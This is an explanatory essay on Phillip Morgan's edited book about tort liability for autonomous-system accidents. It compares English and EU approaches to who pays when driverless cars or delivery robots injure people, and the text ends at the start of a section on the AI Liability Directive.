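# Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents, edited by Phillip Morgan

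## The book, its contributors and its reviewers

*Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents: Common and Civil Law Perspectives* is a collection of ten essays about who should pay when a machine that acts without continuous human control injures someone. Phillip Morgan, a tort lawyer at the University of York, edited the book, and Edward Elgar Publishing released the 276-page hardback on 13 October 2023.

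Accident law mostly assumes a human wrongdoer, such as a careless driver or an employee whose carelessness the law attributes to a company. The contributors ask how well such law works when the "wrongdoer" is a machine, and what lawmakers should change if it works badly.

### The law of one road accident

If a delivery van hits a cyclist who has no contract with the driver or the delivery company, any claim for compensation lies in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Continental lawyers often call this field delict or extra-contractual liability, and *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence* treats the second term as equivalent to tort.

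In England the cyclist would normally sue the driver in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. The cyclist has to show that the driver fell below the standard of an experienced, skilled and careful motorist, and a collision without evidence of fault is not enough. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2025), a chapter written for a different book, that this standard applies to everybody, so a learner can be negligent while doing their best. Proving fault is usually cheap because courts treat it as a matter of common sense and do without expert witnesses, and most cases settle before trial.

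If the driver was at work, the delivery company is liable too. Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for a tort committed by another. The company need not have done anything wrong itself, but the driver must have committed a tort, a requirement that matters a great deal when there is no driver.

If the brakes failed instead, product liability would allow the cyclist to claim against the van's producer, and against certain suppliers, for harm caused by a defective product. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The cyclist does not have to prove that the producer was careless, but must identify the defect and show that it caused the crash, which requires engineers. Victims of ordinary collisions can already bring such claims, but according to Morgan they don't,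 because suing the driver is much simpler.

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of fault. Some countries also apply strict liability to driving, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove that the driver was careless. England does not apply it to human drivers.

Judges made much of this English law, including the rule about learners, which rests on the Court of Appeal's 1971 decision in *Nettleship v Weston*. Common law systems such as England's consist largely of such decisions, whereas the civil law systems of most of continental Europe start from a code. Under Hungary's Civil Code of 2013, "a person carrying out hazardous activities shall compensate for the resulting damage", and the code does not define which activities are hazardous. A Hungarian court faced with a new machine can therefore begin by interpreting a broad clause,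 while an English court is more likely to begin by asking how far earlier decisions apply. The contrast is smaller for defective products. The 1987 Act implemented a European directive of 1985, so the two traditions have worked from much the same text.

If a computer drives the van instead, there is no negligent driver to sue, because the van is property and property cannot commit a tort. The company's vicarious liability also disappears, because it depended on the driver's tort. Morgan calls this loss of a claim a liability gap, and lawyers disagree about how to fill it and whether it needs a single solution. The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, describes in *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* a school of thought that would make developers and users strictly liable for anything their AI system does. The institute's project committee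 did not accept that strict liability was the only solution.

English law has had to adapt to a new kind of vehicle before, when cars arrived. It imposed strict liability for traction engines and steam rollers but adopted a fault rule for cars. Morgan attributes this to a leisured motoring class that worried about its own liability, and to the lobby that grew up around it. Parliament made motor insurance compulsory in 1930. With insurers paying, judges raised the standard of care so far that an Australian judge remarked in 1993 that the courts had in substance turned the reasonably prudent driver into "the perfectionist". Courts still call drivers who fall short of this standard negligent, although many of them have done nothing blameworthy.

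Morgan worries that if courts forget how much compulsory insurance shaped the rules for motorists, they may apply the same demanding approach to defendants who have no insurance, or whose careers a finding of negligence could end. In their *Introduction* to *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ernest Lim and Morgan argue more generally that legal changes that begin with a new technology go on to affect private law well beyond it, citing Morgan's opening chapter in the Elgar collection as authority. If they are right, the rules that courts and parliaments write for driverless vans could eventually affect builders or dentists.

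### The ten chapters

Thirteen people wrote the book.

| Chapter | Authors | Subject | Legal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phillip Morgan | Challenges for tort law and future developments | |
| 2 | Jan De Bruyne and Orian Dheu | Liability for damage caused by AI, and current proposals | |
| 3 | Erica Palmerini | Existing liability regimes, reform proposals and new types of damage | European Union |
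| 4 | Ryan Abbott | AI-generated torts | |
| 5 | Henrique Sousa Antunes | The European Parliament's 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI | European Union |
| 6 | Attila Menyhárd | Robots and liability for complex systems | |
| 7 | Özgün Çelebi and Ayşegül Buğra Şar | Medical malpractice and insurance when computers help to diagnose | |
| 8 | Mitja Kovac | Torts by autonomous AI, in comparative law and economics | |
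| 9 | Simon Baughen | Civil liability for unmanned cargo ships | |
| 10 | Kyriaki Noussia and Maria Glynou | Robots in the oil and gas industry | |

The descriptions of chapters 3 and 7 are based on their abstracts, and the others on the chapter titles. The last column names a legal system only where a title or abstract identifies one. An author's address would be a poor guide to the legal system discussed. For instance, chapter 7's two authors both have posts at Koç University in Istanbul, but their abstract does not mention Turkish law or any other country's.

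The chapters are organised by proposal, doctrine and industry, and no chapter title names a country. Comparative lawyers often assemble books from national reports, each covering one country's law, but the contents list shows none. Chapters 2, 3 and 5, whose titles refer to proposals, regulatory strategies or a parliamentary resolution, take up 91 of the 257 pages before the index, which fits the publisher's description of the book as having a focus on EU-level developments. The chapters on medicine, shipping, and oil and gas take up 68 pages in total. A reader who wants to know how a particular country would treat a particular accident will probably have to piece the answer together from chapters written for other purposes.

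Some of the European material took several years to develop. Chapter 5, *Civil liability applicable to artificial intelligence* (2023), discusses a resolution that the European Parliament approved on 20 October 2020. Sousa Antunes circulated *Civil Liability Applicable to Artificial Intelligence* (2020) as a working paper that year, with the same full title as the chapter, including the words "a preliminary critique".

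The word "accidents" in the book's title is a little narrow for its contents. In the abstract of *AI Systems and the Issue of Liability* (2023), Palmerini identifies new types of damage caused by intelligent systems as a critical problem that deserves more attention. For some of them, Palmerini suggests using the law on unlawful processing of personal data, at least until a specific body of law on algorithmic torts develops, if it ever does. Such damage is very different from an accident involving a van and a bicycle. "Autonomous" also has to be read loosely. According to the abstract of *Artificial intelligence and medical decision-making* (2023), Buğra and Çelebi discuss computing systems that they regard as neither devices dependent on a human nor autonomous and trustworthy agents. A doctor who relies on such a system can still be sued, so the difficulty in medicine is different from the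 one with the driverless van.

Most of the book's text is behind a paywall. Morgan's 2025 chapter on driverless cars is the fullest openly available statement of Morgan's views. It covers negligence, product liability and insurance at length, and refers readers to De Bruyne and Dheu's chapter for the detail on defective products. It is good evidence of Morgan's views, but not of how they are presented in chapter 1.

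### Phillip Morgan

Morgan wrote about vicarious liability before turning to machines. The earliest publication listed at White Rose Research Online is "Recasting Vicarious Liability", published in the *Cambridge Law Journal* in 2012. Later articles cover company groups, foster care, and professional and amateur footballers. Many of these relationships do not fit neatly into the standard model of employer and employee. According to an older University of York profile, *Dr Phillip Morgan*, the Court of Appeal cited two of Morgan's articles in 2012 in a leading case on whether a Roman Catholic diocese could be vicariously liable for a priest. A machine that does an employee's job raises a related difficulty, and Morgan has since argued for a statutory form of vicarious liability to deal with it.

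Morgan's practice at the Bar also seems to have influenced the 2025 chapter, which repeatedly considers what a claim would cost to bring, a question easily overlooked in academic writing on AI liability. Morgan qualified as a barrister in 2007, trained on large commercial cases, and then moved to chambers that handled insurance, personal injury and clinical negligence, appearing regularly in the County Courts. These courts try most motor accident claims, few of which are worth much money. A right to sue a software developer is of little use to a cyclist with a broken wrist if the expert evidence would cost more than the damages.

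Much of Morgan's work on autonomous systems has been with engineers and philosophers. The University of York's *Project team* page lists Morgan among the researchers on a project that combined computer science, philosophy and law, and mentions two other funded projects, including a European one on robots for inspection and maintenance. Morgan also co-wrote *Mind the Gaps* (2019), a paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on assuring the safety of autonomous systems from an engineering, ethical and legal perspective. When the Elgar collection appeared, Morgan was a Reader, a British academic rank just below professor. The university's current profile, *Professor Phillip Morgan*, gives Morgan's title as Chair of Private Law. Morgan now leads the legal side of SAINTS, York's £8 million doctoral training centre for safe AI, and sits part-time as a judge in two tribunals.

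The 2024 handbook with Lim is the broader of Morgan's two edited books. It covers at least nineteen areas of private law, from contract to corporate law, with five chapters on tort. The Elgar collection is entirely about tort.

### Reception

The publisher's page carries one comment under the heading "Critical Acclaim". In it Ugo Pagallo, a professor at the University of Turin who works on AI law, calls the volume "an impressive guide for both scholars and legislators". This is an endorsement that the publisher uses to sell the book, not a review. Pagallo knows the subject well, having written *The Laws of Robots* (2013), which Morgan's 2025 chapter cites several times. But he is also connected to Morgan. The University of York lists Pagallo and Ryan Abbott, who wrote chapter 4, on the expert panel advising the York project on which Morgan worked.

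Szpotakowski (2024), of the University of Leeds School of Law, reviewed the collection in *Book Reviews*, published in the *Journal of Professional Negligence* (volume 40, issue 4, pages 184 to 188). The review came out on 1 December 2024, a little over a year after the book. The full text is in a subscription database, and the open repository entry has only the reference, without the reviewer's verdict. Morgan is the journal's book review editor.

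There is little evidence so far that other scholars have used the chapters. The repository of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa lists three citations of Palmerini's chapter in Scopus, a large index of academic literature. The handbook introduction cites chapter 1 and the 2025 article on driverless cars cites chapter 2, but Morgan contributed to both the introduction and the article.

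## A driverless car with no negligent driver: Morgan's argument and Abbott's alternative

Suppose a driverless taxi fails to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks her leg. Like the cyclist hit by the computer-driven van, she has no negligent driver to sue and no vicarious liability claim against the firm, so she has to find another defendant.

The opening chapter is paywalled, so this section takes Morgan's views from two chapters written for other books. It uses the abstract of *Tort Law and AI* (2024), from the handbook with Lim, and the full text of the 2025 chapter on driverless cars. In the 2025 chapter, Morgan cites the opening chapter once, when urging the UK to follow the European Union in rethinking product liability. Morgan credits the handbook chapter, not the opening chapter, with introducing tech-impartiality, the principle on which much of the argument depends.

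### Suing the people behind the machine

Whether there is a human to sue depends on how automated the car is. The usual scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives with some help from the car. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person may have to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over but may work only in limited conditions, as driverless taxis do. A Level 5 car could go anywhere.

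If someone was meant to supervise the car, the victim can sue that person for failing to step in. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software repeatedly misclassified her and the safety driver did not intervene in time. Morgan doubts that a claim against a supervisor fully replaces one against a driver, because someone who is only watching may not be able to understand the situation and react in time. English law already holds learner drivers to a standard that they cannot meet but other drivers can. Morgan finds it much more objectionable to blame a supervisor for falling short of a standard that no human could meet.

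Nobody was supervising the taxi, so the pedestrian might sue the companies that built it. One company may have made the car, another the driving software, and others the training data, the updates or the roadside systems that exchange information with it. She would have to identify which company made the mistake, show that a competent developer would not have made it, and prove that it caused the collision. If the software kept learning after delivery, the developer can argue that the real cause was something the software encountered on the road, or a hacker. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, but only where the defendant had sole control of the thing that did the damage, which will often not be the case with a driverless car.

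Morgan adds that some harm may be unforeseeable, which would defeat a negligence claim. This seems the weakest of the objections for cars, because a defendant has to foresee the kind of damage, not the exact software failure behind it, and anyone who writes driving software can foresee that the car might run someone over.

Causation is a more serious problem, though lawyers disagree about how serious. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the Taskforce accepts that opaque systems can make causation hard to prove, but considers this no harder than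 other problems English courts already handle. The Taskforce points to the rule on "material contribution", familiar from industrial disease cases, which can make a careless party liable even if the claimant cannot show that taking care would have prevented the harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, give the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one using an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold.

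That rule would help a pedestrian who could already prove that several companies had been careless, but it would not help her prove it or cover her experts' fees. Morgan's most persuasive point is about cost. A claim against a developer may require simulations and an analysis of the car's logs, even if the injury is only a broken leg.

### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

Under product liability she would not have to prove carelessness, but the 1987 Act was written when products were mostly physical objects. It covers "any goods or electricity". The taxi counts as goods, as does software supplied on a physical medium, but an update sent over the air may not. A producer also has a defence if the defect was absent when it supplied the product, which makes a claim harder if a later update, or the car's own learning, caused the failure.

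Another defence, known as the state-of-the-art defence, protects a producer if it could not have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts interpret this defence fairly narrowly, but Morgan thinks it could seriously weaken claims about machine learning, where a fault may be undiscoverable until it injures someone.

The pedestrian would also have to prove a defect. Morgan has no doubt that driverless cars will sometimes drive in ways that would be negligent in a human, even though no individual was at fault and the car was not legally defective. It is hard to know how common such cases would be, since a judge might well find the car defective because people are entitled to expect a taxi to stop at a crossing. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, a page on its current review of the subject, there are few reported cases under the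 Act, and they suggest that claimants can face significant difficulty proving defect and causation in complex technical disputes.

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms to Parliament, now agrees with much of Morgan's diagnosis. Its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), call the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation on provisional reforms. Software and AI systems would count as products, including when a customer downloads them. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, a court could presume the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The long-stop, an outer time limit on claims, would restart when a producer substantially modified the product.

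However, the Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, so some form of the state-of-the-art defence would remain. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. The European Union has already updated its rules.

### The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

Parliament has already given the pedestrian a way around these difficulties for accidents on the road. Under the relevant part of the 2018 Act, in force since April 2021, the insurer of an automated vehicle is liable for damage the vehicle causes while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The pedestrian does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the taxi was defective. If the taxi was uninsured, its owner is liable instead. After paying her, the insurer can bring a subrogated claim against anyone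 else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

The 2018 Act originally applied only to vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaced the list with an authorisation procedure. Under the bill that became the 2024 Act, as Morgan describes it, ministers must draw up safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The bill otherwise left the 2018 liability rules unchanged.

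Morgan calls the 2018 Act a sticking plaster. It compensates the victim, but the insurer who then sues the manufacturer has to rely on negligence or the 1987 Act, with most of the problems already described. Insurers have some advantages over a pedestrian in bringing these claims: they have money and litigation experience, can notice that one model of car keeps making the same mistake, and can afford to lose money on a test case if winning it would help them elsewhere. Morgan sees them as indirect regulators, who could put pressure on manufacturers through lawsuits as well as premiums. Insurers would need data from the car, but the 2018 Act does not require anyone to record or share it.

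James Goudkamp is less hopeful about the lawsuits. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, from the same handbook, he suspects that insurers will mostly pursue the drivers of other vehicles, because they can enforce a judgment against those drivers' British insurers. A manufacturer may be overseas, and product liability claims in the UK are expensive and seldom succeed. If he is right, British motorists' premiums will cover much of the cost of foreign companies' mistakes, and manufacturers will face little pressure except when insurers charge more to cover their cars.

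Both writers also object to the scheme's boundaries. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it, so Level 3 vehicles are excluded. Goudkamp imagines a pedestrian hit by a monitored car because its technology was faulty, when the human monitor had no real chance to prevent the collision. She has no claim under the 2018 Act, because the car needed monitoring, and none against the monitor, who did nothing wrong. She would have to sue the manufacturer, a remedy Parliament thought inadequate for this kind of case.

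People whom the Act does cover do better than other road victims. If a human-driven taxi and a driverless one each hit a pedestrian despite faultless driving, only the person hit by the driverless taxi can recover. A bystander who suffers psychiatric harm from watching the accident also seems to have a claim if the car was driving itself, even if the victim was a stranger. After an ordinary collision, the bystander would need a close tie of love and affection with the victim. (Victims of driverless cars do worse in one respect, as they have three years to claim for damaged property instead of the usual six.)

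Goudkamp complains that this makes compensation a matter of luck, and asks why it should depend on the type of vehicle and not, for example, on how badly the victim needs the money. The legislators do not seem to have noticed this, and Goudkamp thinks they gave too little thought to other schemes, such as a state compensation fund or a tax on the sale of automated vehicles. The government did consider making all road users claim on their own insurance, but thought it "too disruptive and costly at this stage". Goudkamp accepts that the unfairness will fade as human-driven cars disappear, but expects that to take decades. Morgan suggests considering strict liability for human drivers too, which would remove the anomaly without taking anything away from people injured by automated vehicles.

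### Tech-impartiality and the missing employee

Morgan's more general complaint about the 2018 Act is that it breaches tech-impartiality, a principle with two parts. The first concerns deterrence. Tort law should neither encourage nor discourage the use of a new technology that poses the same risk to others as the old one, but it may favour a safer technology or discourage a more dangerous one. The second part concerns victims, who should not have fewer rights because a business has replaced its existing way of working with a machine.

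The 2018 Act fails on deterrence because a driverless car exposes its insurer to more liability than an equally safe human driver would. Without the Act, however, a taxi firm that replaced its drivers with equally dangerous machines would escape vicarious liability, and the people it injured would lose their simplest claim. The firm could then save money by automating even if nobody became safer.

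*Tort Law and AI* proposes a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI used in commercial settings. A business would be liable for its AI much as it is for an employee. The Taskforce's statement confirms that an organisation cannot currently be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, but in a taxi with no human operator there may be no such employee. The statement does not bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

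The Taskforce identifies one existing way to hold the business itself liable. Some organisations owe a "non-delegable" duty, which they cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability to an injured patient by blaming the developer. Employers owe their staff a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. But these duties are rare and usually depend on an existing relationship, such as that between a school and its pupils, and a taxi firm has no such relationship with a stranger on a crossing.

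The 2018 Act already protects the pedestrian, so she does not need Morgan's remedy. The remedy would matter more to a visiting lorry driver struck by a driverless forklift truck inside a private warehouse. The warehouse is not a road or public place, and the visitor is not the warehouse firm's employee. If a careless human had been driving the forklift, the firm would have been vicariously liable.

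A statute of this kind would still need a test for when the machine had done something wrong, and the abstract does not give one. The 2025 chapter repeatedly describes the problem as a car driving in a way that would be negligent if a human were driving, which suggests that the court should judge the taxi as if a human had driven it that way. This test works well for the taxi at the crossing, and victims would not often lose, since courts already expect near-perfect driving from motorists.

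The human test works less well where people and machines have different abilities. Suppose a child runs out at night. The taxi's sensors should have detected her in time, but because of a fault it hits her. If no human driver could have seen her, the human test finds no negligence. That is consistent with tech-impartiality, as the child would have had no claim against a human driver either, but it excuses a failure to do something the machine was built to do. For some systems, such as one that steers two hundred warehouse robots at once, there is no useful human comparison because no person has ever done the task.

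The question still arises under strict liability when the victim was also careless. If the pedestrian had stepped out while looking at her phone, her damages under the 2018 Act would be reduced to reflect her share of the blame, and a court would need something to compare her carelessness with. The Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as fault for this purpose, but requires the court to make the same reduction as in a claim against some other person, whom it does not identify. Goudkamp suggests that this person may be a hypothetical human motorist who drove as the vehicle did, and calls the provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment". Morgan worries that they could introduce human standards indirectly. The Law Commission decided to leave them unchanged until real cases showed how they worked.

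The British Columbia Law Institute rejects strict liability as the only solution, which leaves room for a remedy like Morgan's. His would make the business liable even if it was not at fault, but only if the machine had behaved badly. *AI Harm and Civil Liability* (2024), a CBABC article on the institute's report, mentions chatbots that give dangerous advice as well as driverless cars that hit people. Motor insurance makes strict liability relatively easy to bear on the roads, but there may be no equivalent for chatbots, which is a practical reason to avoid a single rule.

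### Abbott's reasonable computer

Ryan Abbott's chapter in the collection, "AI-Generated Torts", is also behind the paywall. Its title is similar to "computer-generated torts", a term from Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), an American law review article that sets out his position at length. The chapter may differ from the article.

Abbott argues that tort law is an obstacle to safety because it appears to treat accidents caused by computers more strictly than those caused by people. If a person causes an accident, the victim generally has to prove negligence, but if a computer causes the same accident, its supplier faces strict product liability. This stricter rule applies even when the computer would cause fewer accidents than the person it might replace.

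Abbott would change the rule for computers doing work that a person could reasonably do. The manufacturer would first have to prove that its system was, on average, safer than people. The court would then ask whether the computer's act was negligent, much as it would for a human driver, and would ignore how well anyone had designed the computer. The manufacturer and other suppliers would still pay, since a computer owns nothing. In one of Abbott's examples, a new taxi company has an entirely driverless fleet. The driving software would qualify for the negligence test because a person could drive instead, but the engine would not, because no person could do what an engine does.

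Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, argued that a test based on the machine's activity would be simpler than one based on its design. It might be simpler for the pedestrian, who could show that the taxi failed to stop at a crossing and would not need to find the fault in its software. Evidence about the whole fleet would be harder to produce. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death for every 200 million miles, but the victim's lawyers show that there has been one for every 50 million, and the manufacturer goes back to strict liability. A dispute like that would cost far more than the damages for a broken leg, although a single test case might settle the question for a whole model of car.

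Abbott and Morgan have more in common than their proposals suggest. Law Gazette's *The Reasonable Robot*, a review of Abbott's 2020 book, describes the book's theme as "legal neutrality", meaning that the law should not discriminate between human and artificial intelligence. Morgan would agree with much of that, but they differ over how product liability works in practice. Abbott sees it as a strict rule that burdens manufacturers, while Morgan thinks claims are so difficult and expensive that victims hardly ever bring them.

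In England, Morgan's argument is stronger than Abbott's when applied to the 1987 Act. An English manufacturer might even refuse Abbott's bargain, because it would have to prove that its cars were safer than people, and victims would no longer have to prove a defect. Abbott's complaint fits the 2018 Act much better, since that Act makes someone pay without proof of fault or defect.

They would also make different companies pay. Abbott considered making owners liable, which he compared to an employer's vicarious liability, but objected that owners may be the most likely victims and that manufacturers are best placed to make the technology safer. The first objection is weak when the owner is a taxi company. Manufacturers do control the design, but the taxi company decides which cars to buy, how to maintain them and where to send them, and it can negotiate for the manufacturer to cover its losses.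 A pedestrian could also identify the taxi company more easily than the supplier of its software.

Abbott's more radical proposal is to judge human drivers against computers once computers are safer than humans and practical to use. He imagines someone driving at 40 miles an hour who hits a child running into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, no matter how quickly a human could have reacted. He would allow exceptions, such as when the technology was unavailable or prohibitively expensive. People could still drive, but at their own risk, and driving as well as humanly possible would no longer be a defence.

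This conflicts with Morgan's objection to blaming supervisors for missing a standard that no human can reach. Abbott replies that the law already treats people with slow reflexes or poor eyesight similarly, and that it makes no difference to victims whether a person or a computer ran them over. This is a good argument for compensating the child but a weaker one for calling the driver negligent. Morgan's suggestion of strict liability for all motorists would compensate the child without a finding of negligence.

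Courts could go part of the way under existing law by asking whether a reasonable person would have used the machine. The Taskforce has warned professionals that they could be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. According to Lavy, Munden and colleagues in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Abbott was in the expert group that the statement's drafters consulted. He had considered the reasonable-person approach in 2018 and thought it worse than his own. Suppose that self-driving cars are generally ten times safer than people but only half as safe on ice, and a careful human driver skids on black ice. She loses if the court asks whether she should have been driving at all, because the machine is generally safer, but she probably wins if it asks what the machine would have done on the same ice.

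## One robot accident under the European Union's proposals

The European Union has been working since 2017 on the problems that Morgan and Abbott discuss, and its drafts cover all kinds of AI systems, not only cars. Chapters 2, 3 and 5 deal with these efforts, and chapter 6 with robots in private law more generally.

The drafts lead to very different results even for a simple accident. Suppose a delivery company runs robots along the pavements of a European city. One night the manufacturer updates their software, and the next morning a robot fails to recognise a man crouching to tie his shoelace. It knocks him over and he breaks his hip. Nobody was steering the robot, and the man has no contract with either company.

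### What the civil codes already offer

Without new European law, the man would rely mainly on the civil code of the country he was in. Continental codes contain several rules that might apply to a robot accident, but the title of Attila Menyhárd's chapter in *Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents* does not show which solution Menyhárd prefers.

In Hungary the man would invoke the clause on hazardous activities. The company would have to pay unless it could prove that something unavoidable and outside its own activity caused the accident. But he would first have to persuade the court that running a pavement robot is hazardous. *Liability for Intelligent Robots* points out that the danger of an autonomous car comes mainly from its engine, as with any other car, although AI can add new dangers. A suitcase-sized robot moving at walking pace is harder to call hazardous, and any hazard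 lies mostly in its software.

The French Civil Code makes a person liable for damage caused by a thing in their custody, even if the thing was not dangerous and its keeper was not careless. Custody means use, direction and control. The delivery company used the robot and decided where to send it, but the manufacturer changed the robot's behaviour overnight, so the company could argue that it did not control the part that failed. French courts have sometimes distinguished control over a thing's use from control over its internal structure.

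Under German law, an employer is liable for harm that a helper causes at work unless it proves that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. Because a helper is a person, a court would have to extend this rule to robots by analogy. Even then, the company might escape liability by showing that it had bought a reputable robot and supervised it. Morgan's statutory vicarious liability would help the man more, because English employers do not have this defence.

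Fonseca, Sequeira and Xavier, in *Liability for AI Driven Systems*, ask whether fault-based liability is still appropriate when nobody can tell which of several actors caused the damage. Rules on custody and hazardous activities partly avoid this difficulty by making one person liable, but not always the same person, and the man's prospects would vary from country to country.

### Electronic persons and operators

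In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. In the same resolution, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds, and limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund.

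If the robot were an electronic person, the man could sue it without having to work out which company was to blame. But a robot has no money of its own, so he could collect only what its insurance or a compensation fund would pay. A law could let him claim directly from the insurer or fund without making the robot a person.

The European Parliament had abandoned the idea of giving AI systems legal personality by the time it adopted the October 2020 resolution that chapter 5 examines. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) calls this unnecessary, because harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Parliament cannot normally introduce legislation itself, so it attached a draft regulation and asked the Commission to propose it.

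The draft focuses on operators. The delivery company is a "frontend operator" because it benefits from running the system and has some control over the risk. The manufacturer is a "backend operator" because it continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, but the draft leaves backend operators who are also producers to product liability law. The man would therefore claim against the delivery company under the new regulation and against the manufacturer under the old directive.

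If the robot counted as high-risk, the company would be strictly liable. It could not defend itself by proving it had been careful or by blaming the robot's autonomy. It could rely only on force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) or on the man's own share of the blame. The company would have to carry liability insurance. Once it had paid him in full, it could seek reimbursement from the manufacturer if the robot was defective.

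The draft would cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Everybody hurt in the same operation of the same system would share those amounts. For injuries, the draft lists medical costs, lost earnings and increased needs, but not pain, which might be the most serious loss for a retired man with a broken hip.

For all other AI systems, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault unless the operator proves otherwise. The delivery company would have to show that it chose a suitable robot, put it into service properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. The last requirement is perverse in this accident, because installing the update that caused the injury would help the company prove that it had taken care. The man would probably lose against the company and have to pursue the manufacturer under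 product liability rules that were weak on defects arising after sale.

So the result depends on the robot's category, and the annex that should list the high-risk systems is blank in the adopted text. The draft's recitals support the man's case, because they contrast people on a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with hospital patients who have agreed to an operation. But a high-risk system must also have a significant potential to cause harm, and a slow, light robot may not. Parliament wanted strict liability to apply to unassessed systems that caused repeated serious incidents. If such a system was later listed as high-risk, the listing would apply from the first proven incident. The man might therefore not know which rule applied to him until robots had hurt several other people.

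### Objections to the risk categories

Henrique Sousa Antunes, who wrote chapter 5, thinks the split contradicts the resolution's own assumptions. He argues this at length in *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial* (2021), an article in Portuguese that he finished a month after the vote. Its title closely matches the chapter's, but the chapter may differ.

The resolution compares an operator to the owner of a car. Sousa Antunes replies that the law on car accidents does not switch between strict liability and fault depending on how dangerous a journey is, so a new van in a city and an old car on a country road fall under the same rule. The 1985 directive on defective products does not distinguish dangerous products from fairly safe ones either. European lawmakers made producers strictly liable because modern industrial production had made some defects inevitable and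 hard to trace to anyone's fault, and AI makes that problem worse. The features that troubled Parliament, such as dependence on outside data and exposure to hackers, are common to AI systems generally.

Strict liability for harmless software would cost operators little, because such software seldom injures anybody. The fact that AI systems include much harmless software is therefore a weaker reason than it seems for treating them differently from cars, which are all dangerous. Sousa Antunes suspects that the split was really meant to protect a young industry. Parliament said that the highly autonomous systems for which it wanted compulsory insurance were still very rare, so at first most victims would have had to rely on the fault rules.

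Those rules are odd too, because they would make the company pay if a hacker had made the robot attack the man and the hacker was untraceable or had no money. Sousa Antunes regards this as strict liability in a system that is supposed to depend on fault.

Sousa Antunes also objects to the caps. Parliament justified low limits on the ground that they concern harm to one person from one operation, but its definition of high risk takes account of how many people a system could hurt. Portuguese traffic law sets different limits for individual and collective transport, and he suggests something similar for AI. If a bad update caused a fleet to injure fifty pedestrians, whether they had to share €2 million might depend on whether a court considered the fleet to be one system or fifty.

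Sousa Antunes's own solution, which goes back to 2017, is an electronic person with proper funding. Failing that, he thinks victims of high-risk systems should receive money from social security or from a separate compensation fund financed by AI operators. The man with the broken hip would not have to prove who was liable, and the companies could argue afterwards about who should bear the cost. This is attractive for the injured man, but Sousa Antunes would leave lower-risk activities to ordinary liability, so someone would still have to decide whether a pavement robot is high-risk.

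Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, avoid that line by classifying the harm instead of the machine. They do not rule out leaving the law of England and Wales alone, but they find it arbitrary that a person's error could lead to damages when the same error by a computer would not. For death and personal injury, they propose strict liability for defective AI. The man could sue both the delivery company, which used the AI in its business, and the business that supplied the AI.

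If the robot had only crushed his laptop, his claim would depend on fault. Soyer and Tettenborn argue that an injury can ruin someone who has no insurance against it, while most owners insure their property, so strict liability for property damage would mainly benefit insurers. But they would have courts decide fault by asking whether the robot's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it. If so, the business responsible for the robot would pay, even if no human had been careless. Morgan's proposal is very similar. Soyer and Tettenborn would use the same test for injuries to privacy, reputation and dignity, and would add no special liability for purely financial losses.

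They dismiss the idea of electronic persons because in practice a human, or a company acting through humans, has to hold the money and buy the insurance. They also reject Parliament's presumption of fault, which they think would treat AI differently from everything else without good reason.

Their own scheme is weak in its definition of a defect. They would ask whether the AI performed the function reasonably expected of it, because the public does not yet know how much safety to expect. The delivery robot delivered the groceries, so a court could call it defective only by saying that its function includes not knocking people over. The court would then still have to decide how safe the robot ought to be. They would also keep the state-of-the-art defence for as long as ordinary product liability has it, so the man could still lose on that ground.

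### The AI Liability Directive that never became law

In September 2022 the Commission published two draft directives instead of proposing Parliament's regulation. One covered fault-based claims and the other defective products. A directive sets out what member states' law must achieve and leaves them to write it, whereas a regulation applies directly.

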